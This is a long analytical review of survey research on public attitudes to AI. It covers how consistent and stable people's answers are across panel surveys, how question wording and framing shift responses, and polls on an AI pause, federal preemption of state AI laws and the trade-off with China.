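Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment with fictitious political statements. A pessimistic statement about jobs raised support for political intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6, as constraint predicts. But when people chose among specific policies, every statement, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. The pessimistic and optimistic statements had diverging effects on support for taxing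 robots, and the optimistic one raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points. People connected their beliefs to general support for intervention and to the policies that obviously matched, but not to most other policies.

The belief that AI replaces workers does affect one attitude beyond AI, trust in democracy. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026) describes experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. Those who read about AI replacing workers reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to get involved in the politics of AI than those who read about AI creating work.

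Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, examined the tradeoffs behind these preferences with another conjoint experiment, on about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Each person judged four of 81 scenarios in which either AI or offshoring changed prices and employment. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and increased data science jobs by a quarter. People cared about prices at least as much as jobs. They preferred AI to offshoring, and this preference was especially strong among Democrats. The team reported in 2024 that support for AI fell when it came with job losses.

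People who had never considered these scenarios responded sensibly to what was in them, which is some evidence that they have settled values to draw on, even if they have no settled opinion about AI. But the averages would move in the same directions, with effects half as large, if half the respondents weighed each scenario carefully and the other half clicked at random.

### Everyone's job but mine

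More workers see AI as a threat to jobs in general than to their own. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* surveyed over 1,500 American workers and found that 42% called AI a threat to the availability or quality of jobs broadly, while 24% called it a direct threat to their own career. This gap is not necessarily a contradiction or a sign of wishful thinking.

Workers can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still expect to keep their own without contradicting themselves. Suppose AI will eliminate one job in ten, every worker faces the same risk, and everyone knows this. All of them would then tell a pollster that AI will reduce the number of jobs, and none would expect to lose her own, because each has a 90% chance of keeping it.

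Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, analysed a Pew survey from December 2022 in which 71% of workers expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally and 40% expected one on themselves. Ford's formal argument starts from a worker who judges her own risk perfectly. A translator and a plumber may agree that AI will disrupt the labour market, while only the translator expects to suffer from it. Across many such pairs, the link between general and personal expectations will be well short of one-to-one even though everyone is right. We therefore can't infer from the size of the gap between these expectations whether people are fooling themselves.

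Ford's figures also show how closely the two answers fit. Comparing workers with similar jobs and backgrounds, those who expected a major general impact were about 43 points likelier to expect a major personal one. Combined with the overall percentages, that implies roughly 52% against 9%. Only about one worker in 40 would have expected AI to transform her own work and not work in general. (This is approximate, since Ford's 43 points adjusts for other differences between workers.)

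The link was stronger among people who used AI several times a day or more, at about 50 points compared with 40 for lighter users. Ford takes this to mean that using AI makes people more aware of the danger. That may be so, but the survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 35% of workers counted as heavy users. Most of them must have been thinking of things like recommendations and voice assistants, from which they could learn little about whether AI can do their jobs.

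A pollster would need numerical answers to catch a real error. If workers on average gave themselves a 5% chance of losing their job to AI and also said that AI would eliminate 20% of existing jobs, they couldn't all be right, because workers' average risk has to equal the share of workers who lose their jobs.

### How tight the links are, compared with other issues

The obvious benchmark is Converse's average gamma of 0.23 between two domestic issues among the American public. By the rough percentages above, Ford's two questions would have a gamma of about 0.84. The comparison is unfair because Converse compared views on different subjects, such as schools and housing. Ford's questions were about the same technology and had the same answer options, so one would expect the answers to go together. The German correlation of about 0.5 between attitudes to AI in healthcare and AI in education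 is a better guide to the coherence of AI opinion, though both of those attitudes are also about AI.

On present evidence, people's answers about AI probably fit together about as well as their answers on a familiar subject such as immigration, as long as the questions stay close to their hopes and fears. Risk beliefs predict support for regulation in several surveys, and beliefs about jobs predict support for taxing automation, but these connections weaken quickly as policies get more specific. The biggest difference from ordinary issues is the role of ideology. Boutyline and Vaisey found that being liberal or conservative is at the centre of political attitudes, with some tie to most of them, while studies of AI disagree about whether ideology matters at all.

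That judgement is shaky, because none of these studies measured AI attitudes and ordinary political attitudes in the same way on the same people. A survey that did would not be expensive. It could ask four questions each about AI's risks, AI regulation, AI and jobs, immigration, taxes and healthcare, with some worded in each direction. Averaging the four answers on each topic would reduce measurement error. If two attitudes have a true correlation of 0.5, single questions with a reliability of 0.5 will correlate at only 0.25, which could be mistaken for the disorganised public Converse described, while averages of four will correlate at 0.40. Asking candidates for office the same questions would also allow Converse's comparison between politicians and the public.

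For Magistro's new project, YouGov will run a four-minute survey four times over 18 months, with 2,000 people each time. The aim is to see how beliefs about AI and work change and whether they still predict policy preferences. If YouGov surveys the same people each time, researchers could also see whether someone who becomes a Substituter starts to want an automation tax.

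## Whether the same people give the same answers over time

A person's answers can be consistent with each other during an interview and still change within a month. Someone who has just told a pollster that AI is dangerous may call for regulation to avoid contradicting herself, then reverse both answers months later. The only way to find out whether answers last is to ask the same people again. Several research groups have done this for AI, but they have published very little about how stable the answers were.

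### Steady averages and steady people

A poll result can stay the same while many people change their answers, and this may be true of Quinnipiac's 73%. If 60 of 100 people say in March that AI is developing too fast, and 20 of them switch to "no" by September while 20 of the other 40 switch to "yes", the poll still shows 60. But 40 people have changed their answers, and the correlation between the two waves is only 0.17.

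Something like this happened in a class of student programmers. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that after extended use, 39.4% of the students trusted AI assistants more and 36.6% trusted them less. The class average probably moved little, though three students in four had changed their answers. (Some of those changes must have been tiny, since any movement on the trust scale counted.)

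An average can even hide a trend that is visible in the percentages. Rafe and Das calculated almost identical averages for Pew's question on excitement and concern in 2021, 2022 and 2024, although the share of people more concerned than excited rose by at least 12 points between 2022 and 2024. This is probably because "more concerned" was coded as the middle of the three answers, so shifts into it from the other two cancelled out in the average.

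### What a third interview adds

Researchers need at least three interviews with the same people to separate real change from measurement error. Achen used this method to estimate the reliability of the Michigan questions.

Call the reliability of the question $R$, and call $s$ the stability, meaning the correlation between people's true attitudes in one wave and the next. Assume that both stay the same throughout and that errors in one wave have nothing to do with errors in another. Neighbouring waves then correlate at $R \times s$. The first and third waves are two steps apart, so they correlate at $R \times s^2$. Dividing one by the other removes the reliability:

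$$s=\frac{r_{13}}{r_{12}}, \qquad R=\frac{r_{12}\times r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

If neighbouring waves correlate at 0.60 and the first and third at 0.54, stability is 0.54/0.60 = 0.90 per interval and reliability is 0.36/0.54 = 0.67. The same 0.60 can mean very different things depending on the third wave:

| Neighbouring waves | First and third waves | Reliability | Stability per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
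| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The top row shows the case where all the instability is measurement error, and the bottom row shows the case where all of it is real change in people's beliefs.

The method needs a large sample. With 500 people, chance alone could easily turn a correlation of 0.54 into 0.48 or 0.60, which moves the estimate of stability anywhere from 0.80 to 1.00. These differences have a large effect over several years. If the interval is a year, a stability of 0.90 means that people's true attitudes five years apart correlate at 0.59, while a stability of 0.80 means they correlate at 0.33.

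Like Achen's correction, the calculation counts any part of an answer that doesn't last as error, whatever the cause. A reliability of 0.67 is equally consistent with a public in which everyone has an attitude but the question measures it imprecisely, and one in which two thirds of people have attitudes that the question measures perfectly and the rest answer at random.

With more waves of interviews, researchers can tell such publics apart. The earlier example about licensing AI developers compared two publics. In the first, 20 people in 100 had fixed views and 80 answered at random, with even odds. In the second, each person gave their preferred answer about 72% of the time. In both, about 40 people in 100 give the same answer in all three waves. After six waves, 22 or 23 people in 100 in the first public have never switched, compared with about 14 in the second. Real publics include leanings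 of every strength, but six waves at least start to show how many people are close to 50–50.

### The Finnish panel

The best published evidence comes from Finland. In *Self-determination and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, Bergdahl, Latikka and colleagues (2023) asked 1,226 adults to respond to 20 statements about AI in May and June 2021, and 828 of them answered again a year later. Twelve statements were favourable and eight were unfavourable, such as "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous". On a scale from 1 to 7, average positivity fell from 4.20 to 4.15 and average negativity from 3.80 to 3.74. Neither change was statistically significant.

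The article gives no correlation between the two years, but it does give the typical distance between a person's score and her own two-year average, which was 0.43 points for positivity and 0.50 for negativity. If the team's statistics program calculated this distance in its usual way, the correlation follows from it and from the spread of scores across people:

$$r \approx 1-\frac{2\times(\text{distance within a person})^2}{(\text{spread across people})^2}$$

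For positivity that is 1 − 2 × 0.43²/1.15², or 0.72. For negativity it is about 0.66. (If the 0.50 were instead the spread of people's changes from one year to the next, negativity would correlate at about 0.92. That is more than one would expect from a scale with a reliability of 0.88 even if nobody had changed at all.)

About 72% of the variation in positivity came from differences between people, and 28% came from changes in the same people's answers from one year to the next. The average fell by 0.05 points, while the typical person's score moved about 0.7 points up or down.

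Some of that movement is measurement error. Dividing 0.72 by the reliability that Bergdahl and colleagues report, between 0.92 and 0.93, gives a true correlation of 0.78. But when reliability is measured at one sitting, a passing mood counts as part of the attitude. Giving people the same scale twice, a few weeks apart, is a better guide. *Attitudes towards AI*, which introduced the 12-statement scale that Gnambs and colleagues' shorter one is based on, reports that 150 German students took it twice, about 31 days apart. Their two scores correlated at 0.80, and few of them will really have changed their minds in that time. If the Finnish scale is about as reliable, the true correlation over a year was about 0.90.

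The Finns also rated AI from 1 to 7 in 12 fields, including medicine, traffic and dating services. By the same calculation, these single ratings correlated at about 0.50 on average over the year, from 0.41 for art and culture to 0.60 for traffic. The measurement-error view predicts that one rating would have a lower correlation than a dozen statements, which correlated at 0.72. Political decision-making had the second-lowest correlation. Hardly anyone in 2021 had seen AI make art or political decisions, whereas driverless cars had been in the news for years, so the pattern also gives the nonattitude view a little support.

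At least some of the change seems to have been real. People who came to feel more in control of technology, or more connected to others through it, also became more positive about AI. These answers all came from the same questionnaire, so a good mood could have raised them together. Mood is a less likely explanation for why people whose income rose became less negative about AI. But this was one of a dozen comparisons, so the result could be due to chance.

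Both waves came before ChatGPT. *A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (2025) continues the panel to 2024, covering the same 12 fields. Its statistical models separate differences between people from changes within them, but the abstract reports only which psychological needs go with positive attitudes and gives no figure for stability. The data would allow the three-wave calculation twice in every field, for 2021–23 and for 2022–24, which could show whether ChatGPT unsettled people's views. The abstract gives 4,904 observations, exactly four for each of the 1,226 people, but the four waves add up to 3,424 interviews. Only 653 people were still answering in 2024, so any estimate of stability would have to come from a much smaller group than the abstract suggests.

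### Other panels on AI

In the conference poster *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) used a three-wave survey of 8,806 people in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland. People with consistently higher political trust, especially in the EU, tended to have more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. This is indirect evidence of lasting attitudes, because a stable trait can't predict answers that people make up afresh each time, unless it also influences what they make up.

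The abstract gives no correlations between waves. The figure of 8,806 people matches the combined size of the six national samples that Bergdahl and colleagues recruited in October and November 2022, so it is evidently the size of the first wave, and fewer people will have answered all three. The answers to four positive and four negative statements about AI would allow the three-wave calculation in six countries. If reliability were similar everywhere but stability differed, national news or politics would explain the difference better than bad questions would.

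The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed a third panel of Americans six times at two-month intervals between September 2024 and July 2025. The data are publicly available. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025), a draft, reports 1,007 participants in the first wave and 514 in the last. They came from the survey website Prolific and don't represent the American public. AI users made up 76% of the first wave and 89% of the last.

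Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* reports no stability figures and lists the analysis as still in progress. According to the institute's *Database API Reference*, the panel answered the 12-statement attitude scale in every wave, with a reliability between 0.92 and 0.95. A researcher could use these data to calculate correlations between all 15 pairs of waves and count how many people ever crossed from one side of the scale to the other.

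A score combining AI's risks and opportunities had a much lower reliability, starting at 0.64, falling to 0.39 in the fifth wave and ending at 0.48. This would be expected if risks and opportunities aren't opposites, as Pew's 2025 figures suggested. Correlations between waves on this score would be low even if no one's opinions changed. The panel also took an 18-question test about AI in each wave, which could be used to compare people who know the subject with people who don't, much as Freeder and colleagues did. But the test's reliability is only about 0.3, so it would separate the two groups poorly.

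The most recent panel, in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), followed only 114 people through three waves over more than a year. Their positive attitudes to AI rose slightly from 3.84 to 3.90, then fell to 3.65. Their negative attitudes rose from 3.45 to 3.54, then fell by more, to 3.17. They seem to have become both less excited and less worried about AI, since people who simply liked it less would have become more negative. Meanwhile, they reported depending on AI more.

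### How AI compares with populism

Researchers have tracked other attitudes over longer periods. Between August 2017 and March 2021, a German election panel asked 5,333 people six times about populism, the belief that politics sets a decent people against a corrupt elite. First-wave scores correlated at 0.71 with scores soon afterwards and at 0.59 with scores more than three years later. On those figures, about 29% of the variation did not last from one interview to the next, 12% changed gradually and 59% lasted throughout.

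Even so, 67% of the panel moved at least once between agreeing, disagreeing and being neutral about populism. The figure was 39% for interest in politics. It was 85% for views of the economy, which makes sense because the economy itself changed when the pandemic began.

The Finnish correlations of 0.72 and 0.66 after a year are similar to those for populism. The comparison favors AI attitudes because longer scales usually give steadier scores. The Finnish scales had 12 and 8 statements, while the German researchers used three statements for each of three parts of populism and took the lowest part as the score. General attitudes to AI are therefore probably no steadier than populist attitudes, but they are far steadier than Converse's work would suggest for a subject that was new to most people.

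### Trends from fresh samples

The most detailed trend comes from *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026). Since April 2024, software set up by Jones, a sociologist, has asked a new group of 11 Americans every day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". On a scale from −3 to +3, the average answer fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the 30 days up to 31 May 2026. Each average comes from about 330 people and has a margin of error of roughly 0.18 points, so the fall is larger than sampling error would explain. It is about a third of a standard deviation.

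Support rose by about 0.41 points a year until April 2025, then fell by about 0.98 points a year. Jones had run a similar weekly survey earlier, with slightly different wording, and its April 2022 average works out to 0.48 on the same scale. A pollster who had asked only in 2022 and 2026 would have concluded that support had not changed.

Jones also let people explain their answers, and 5,965 did. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity multiplied by about 6.5 each year. This suggests that some of the decline came from people considering things they hadn't before, such as the resources that data centres use. It would also explain how support could fall so quickly even if no one answered at random. But because no one takes part twice, the data can't show whether a few people changed their minds completely or many shifted a little.

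Europeans' attitudes to robots shifted in a similar way before the current wave of AI. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel compared Eurobarometer surveys from 2012, 2014 and 2017, covering 80,396 people in 27 countries. General approval of robots fell by 0.21 standard deviations over the five years. Comfort with a robot assisting at work fell by 0.30, nearly all of it after 2014, while comfort with robot surgery rose slightly. Random answers wouldn't produce opposite trends for work and surgery, so Europeans as a whole were distinguishing between uses. But each survey sampled different people, so, as with Jones's data, the results can't show whether individuals kept the same views.

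Most other regular surveys on AI have this limitation. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf questions a new sample of about 1,600 Germans every six months. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) uses surveys from April, August and November 2025, the last two of which asked about AI's impact on society. NORC draws its samples from a standing pool of people, so some of them may have answered both times. If enough did, NORC already has a small panel survey on AI that it could analyse.

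### How panels mislead

Taking part in a panel survey can change what people think. A man who has never thought about AI may start reading about it after an interviewer asks for his opinion, and have a real opinion by the next interview. Researchers call this panel conditioning. *Socialized to (Dis)trust?*, a study of trust in institutions, describes the risk that repeated participation itself produces the stable answers that researchers believe they are measuring. This is a particular problem for research on nonattitudes, because the first interview may lead people without an opinion to form one.

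A three-wave panel is a partial check because people who form an opinion after the first interview should answer more consistently between the second and third interviews than between the first and second. A better check is to ask a fresh sample the same questions in each wave and compare their answers with the panel's.

Drop-out also makes a panel's answers look steadier if people without opinions find the surveys dull and leave. Suppose the half of a panel that stays has a correlation of 0.7 between waves, and the half that left would have had 0.4. If the two halves are otherwise alike, the correlation for everyone is about 0.55. The Finnish panel lost a third of its members in the first year. According to Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Data for the HMC (Human Machine Communication) project*, the Tübingen panel lost about half in ten months, and after the third wave the researchers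 invited back everyone from the first wave, including people who had skipped a wave.

Averages can also shift because participants leave. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes annual interviews about AI with museum professionals, 23 in 2023 and 19 by 2026. The only two collection researchers had left, including one of the strongest critics of AI. The remaining group looked more accepting partly because that critic was gone. The paper also suggests that yearly interviews may have encouraged people to tell a neat story about how their views had grown.

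Measurement error can also look like a change of opinion. *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* discusses why people who give extreme answers tend to look more moderate the next time. Some of them only seemed extreme because of a large error, which they are unlikely to repeat. In the example with a reliability of 0.67 and a stability of 0.90, someone whose measured fear of AI is two standard deviations above average in the first wave has an expected score of 1.2 in the second. But her true fear in the first wave was probably about 1.33, so only 0.13 of the apparent drop of 0.8 is real. A campaigner could easily mistake the rest of the drop for proof that a reassuring advertisement had worked.

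AI is also changing faster than most subjects of opinion research. In the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025), the share of Americans who reported hearing a lot about AI rose from a little over a third to almost half within a year. Someone who thought AI harmless in 2022 and dangerous in 2026 may have been reasonable both times. Correlations don't capture changes that everyone shares. If every person's concern rose by one point, the correlation between the two surveys would still be 1, so researchers need to report averages and correlations together.

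### The panel that would settle it

Most of these panels measure how people feel about AI in general. The Finnish scale comes closest to AI risk, with statements such as "Artificial Intelligence might take control of people", but it has no questions about extinction or regulation. New short scales for large panels have the same gap. LMU Munich's *Measuring attitudes towards AI* presents one with six questions on AI in general, and in *The Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)*, people judge AI applications in various scenarios. Steady feelings about AI in general wouldn't prove that views on regulating it are steady too.

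The GESIS Panel, a long-running German survey, is a good model for a panel on AI. It has asked the same people the same ten questions about the energy transition in 12 waves, and four questions about refugees in 13 (*Beyond Shared Thresholds*, 2026). Fewer than half of those who ever answered the energy questions took part in both the first and last waves, so an AI panel would have to start with many participants.

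A random sample of 5,000 adults would be enough to estimate a correlation to within about 0.02. Interviewers could ask them the four questions per topic already suggested for comparing AI with ordinary issues, adding "no opinion" as an option. The first two interviews should be a month apart, to measure error before many people have really changed their minds, and four more should follow at six-month intervals. Each wave would need about a thousand new people to check whether repeated interviews change people's answers. The survey on beliefs about AI and jobs that YouGov is to run for Magistro could cover part of this if it questions the same people each time.

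The first month would be the most informative, especially for opinions on regulation. If many people's four-question averages changed sides during that month, the results would favor Converse's explanation. If nearly everyone's average stayed on the same side, the remaining choice would be between Achen's explanation and Zaller and Feldman's. To decide between them, interviewers would have to ask people for their reasons and see whether those with reasons on both sides did most of the switching on single questions.

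## Whether answers change with the wording of the question

Panels take months to show whether opinions about AI last, but a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to different wordings of a question, needs only one round of interviews. Small wording effects would suggest that people have settled attitudes, while large and erratic effects would suggest nonattitudes. If answers shifted towards whichever reason the question mentioned, that would suggest people hold mixed considerations.

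### Three questions about a pause

In 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems. To test whether mentioning the letter changed support for a pause, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 American citizens to one of three questions. The plain version asked only whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 57% were in favor and 22% opposed. A one-sided version began with the letter and its signers' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 61% were in favor and 19% opposed. A two-sided version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits, and 60% were in favor and 20% opposed.

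YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the wordings it tested. But each version went to only about 333 people, so the margin of error on the difference between two versions' results was about 7.5 points. The test would miss a real difference of that size half the time.

A few days earlier, YouGov (2023) had asked 20,810 adults the one-sided version, and 69% supported a pause. Support was eight points lower when the second poll used the same wording, a bigger difference than any between the three versions. Either the news or the question order could explain the drop. The letter was more recent news during the first poll, and respondents had just answered a question about whether AI would become more intelligent than humans. Respondents to the second poll had just considered nine ways humanity might end.

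In two YouGov polls, 46% of people were very or somewhat concerned about extinction, even though the question order and answer options differed. In the first poll, YouGov asked about extinction after the question that mentioned "profound risks". In the second, it asked about extinction first, to avoid putting people in a negative frame of mind, and also let them say that AI could not possibly end humanity.

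Naming a cause of extinction mattered much more. Early in the second poll, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race, whatever the cause. Later, 66% said they were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. Anyone with the second concern has reason to have the first, so the first figure should have been at least as high. Presumably many people didn't think of nuclear war until YouGov mentioned it. There is a smaller gap of this kind in polling by Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic-aligned firm, where 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year and 56% were concerned that this would happen because of AI.

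This supports the considerations view, since people with a settled opinion on extinction would not need a reminder of its possible causes. It also means that a poll that asks only about AI and extinction will find more concern than people would express unprompted.

### Giving people a reason first

Researchers can also give people information before asking them a question. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its energy use, or nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The average was 8.5 among people who read nothing. The favourable text raised the average by 20.5 points, and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4.

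Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. On the same scale, it averaged 41.7 among people who had read nothing. The unfavourable text raised it by 5.4 points, and the favourable one lowered it by 4.2, a drop that could be due to chance. A text that changed people's beliefs by 29 points changed their support for regulation by less than a fifth as much, and the average stayed well on the supportive side whichever text people read. One would expect this if support for regulating AI companies depends on many considerations besides electricity.

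Opinions on a narrower policy were easier to change. The favourable text, which was mostly about making buildings more energy-efficient, raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. Few people probably had a view on such subsidies beforehand, so the text may have supplied most of what they knew. Both texts also made people rate themselves as less informed about AI and the environment, perhaps because they realised there was more to know.

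Brodeur and colleagues attributed the text to either a scientist or a journalist, and the choice made almost no difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that people simply defer to whoever is speaking, though neither messenger belonged to a political party.

A longer text about danger has had larger effects on some beliefs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read extracts from articles on catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, and the results on whether humans could lose control of AI were too uncertain to show a change either way. The study compared the same people's answers before and after reading, so some may have guessed what the researchers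 were looking for.

### The word for the technology

Hou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether it matters if writers describe AI as though it were a person. They gave 718 other people neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, in two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the last.

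Changing the name of the technology also had little effect on how many people wanted it carefully managed. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They asked a random third of respondents whether "AI" should be carefully managed, another third about "AI and robots", and the rest about "robots". GovAI's *Appendix C* reports that the three groups gave nearly identical answers, although 10% to 13% of each said they didn't know.

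People apparently wanted careful management of whatever they had in mind, even though they did not think the words meant the same thing. Zhang and Dafoe also asked random groups which of ten products used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, and the answers for nine of the products changed with the word used. The support for careful management may reflect a real attitude to new technology in general, or "carefully managed" may just be hard to disagree with.

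People respond to how capable the technology sounds. Zhang and Dafoe asked every respondent about developing AI and about developing "high-level machine intelligence", which would do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person. On a five-point scale, average support was 0.24 points lower for high-level machine intelligence. The two answers correlated at 0.61, so people who supported one tended to support the other. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI! (2021)* suggests that names could matter because an "automated system" sounds less advanced than "artificial intelligence".

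A recent decision by the American government is awkward for pollsters. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies were still saying "AI" in early December.

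Suppose 70% of people would ban a machine smarter than any human, and 25% would ban ChatGPT. If a fifth of respondents start to hear "superintelligence" as a word for ChatGPT, measured support for banning superintelligence falls to

$$0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 25\% = 61\%$$

Nobody would have changed their mind about either machine. The opposite could happen to questions about everyday AI if a pollster adopted the new word and people pictured something more powerful than a chatbot. Defining the technology in the question would help, though this may not work well for people who know little about what AI can do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that just under half of Americans could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans.

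To keep a trend going, a pollster should ask random halves of the sample the old and new wordings for a few rounds, which would show how much of any change comes from the wording. The term "super intelligence" may also come to signal a party. Trump has called people who don't use it "the enemy", so a question that includes it could remind people of the president before they have thought about the technology.

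### Agreeing with the statement

Campaigners tend to write survey statements they want people to agree with, which makes it hard to tell real support from the habit of agreeing with anything an interviewer reads out.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety policy, reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in *AI Toplines* (2026). In the survey, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. A third statement, which 84% agreed with, combined the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI with the claim that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. A person who doubted the first claim might still have agreed because the second sounded sensible.

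TechNet, a network of technology executives that wants one national AI policy in place of state laws, also found agreement with its position. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) gave 1,978 registered voters 11 statements, all favourable to that position, and between 60% and 72% agreed with each.

The habit of agreeing can't explain everything, because people reject many statements about AI. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed voters anonymous quotations from public figures. Only 32% agreed with a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. The large majorities for an off switch therefore probably reflect more than the habit of agreeing, but measuring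 how much more would require also asking a random half of the sample whether an off switch is unnecessary.

TechNet varied the wording of one statement, apparently at random. About half its sample read that "individual states" should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country, and 64% agreed while 17% disagreed. The rest read about "large states like California or Texas", and 60% agreed while 23% disagreed. Naming California and Texas seems to have made people object a little less to one state setting the rules, maybe because some would be happy to have either of those states set them.

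### Blocking state AI laws

AI polls differ most on whether Congress should stop states from passing their own AI laws, a policy called preemption. The House voted for a ten-year block in May 2025, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. By November, Republican leaders were considering adding a block to the annual military funding bill.

Several organisations polled the public on this, and most had a stake in the answer. In June 2025 the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has publicly warned against preemption, worked with the pollster YouGov to question 763 people who had voted in 2024. Toscano and Bailey (2025) reported the result in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*. The institute polled again in November, this time mentioning the military bill (Institute for Family Studies, *Poll*). That month, Demand Progress, a progressive campaign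 group that also opposes preemption, polled 2,257 likely voters (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). TechNet, which supports a single national policy, polled in the same few days, as did YouGov (2025) on its own behalf, with a sample of 14,928 adults.

| Poll | What it asked about | For limiting states | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toscano and Bailey, June 2025 | Congress blocking states from regulating AI for ten years | 18% | 55% | 27% |
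| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Congress adding a block to a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| YouGov, November 2025 | The federal government blocking states from passing AI laws | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | Not offered |

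(YouGov's figures are in its usual order, from strong support to strong opposition. If the order were reversed, the result would still be almost a tie.)

TechNet's result is the easiest to explain. People who want a federal law but also want states to be free to go further had to choose between two options that didn't describe their view, and "a single national development policy" sounds more orderly than "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". Many people seem to hold this view. When Demand Progress asked about this choice, 53% wanted a minimum federal standard that states could add to, and 34% wanted a single standard that they could not. Together, 87% wanted some federal standard, so TechNet's 71% is compatible with a majority who oppose blocking state laws.

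TechNet also did not offer "don't know" as an answer. On a similar statement with that option, 19% chose it. TechNet repeated its either-or question after a series of further questions, mostly about the drawbacks of state laws, and support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75%. That is a small gain after so much persuasion, but people had already heard about competition with China before they first answered.

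Some of the opposition that the Institute for Family Studies found in November might have been to attaching an unrelated policy to a military funding bill. But the institute had got almost the same result in June without mentioning the military, though the ten-year term might have put people off then. Neither explanation accounts for how close the split was when YouGov asked nearly the same question for itself. In November, support for a block was 19% in the institute's poll and 34% in YouGov's, and the samples are much too large for chance to explain the difference. The institute polled voters, while YouGov polled adults in general, who are probably less interested in politics, but that would more naturally lead to uncertainty than to support.

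Sponsors' interests don't explain the pattern either. Demand Progress and the Institute for Family Studies both oppose preemption, yet their results were far apart. Demand Progress even asked first whether technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, which ought to have made people more hostile to blocking state laws. (Toscano and Stone say they tried to make their own questions neutral, and several respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry.)

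These polls are better evidence for nonattitudes than any of the randomised experiments. Preemption concerns which level of government should act, and most people have had little reason to think about it. When small differences between questions move support by 15 points, many respondents probably inferred their answers from the wording.

Answers changed again when the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey offered likely voters a compromise among three options. Half said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation, 20% said states should be free to set their own rules, and 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI. The institute's summary, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), adds the first two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. TechNet could just as fairly add the first and third groups and say that 66% want state regulation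 to end once Congress acts. Both totals include the half who chose the compromise, and one more question could establish what those people want to happen to state laws afterwards.

### Rules that might cost the lead over China

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that such rules would let China overtake the United States. A forced trade-off question, which makes people choose between two things they want, should show whether they still support AI rules when faced with this argument.

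Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive causes, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this meant potentially giving up America's lead in AI to China. Even with that trade-off, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. The firm had also found a majority for stricter rules in March 2025, when the question said they would make American companies less competitive globally. In that survey, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's AI development.

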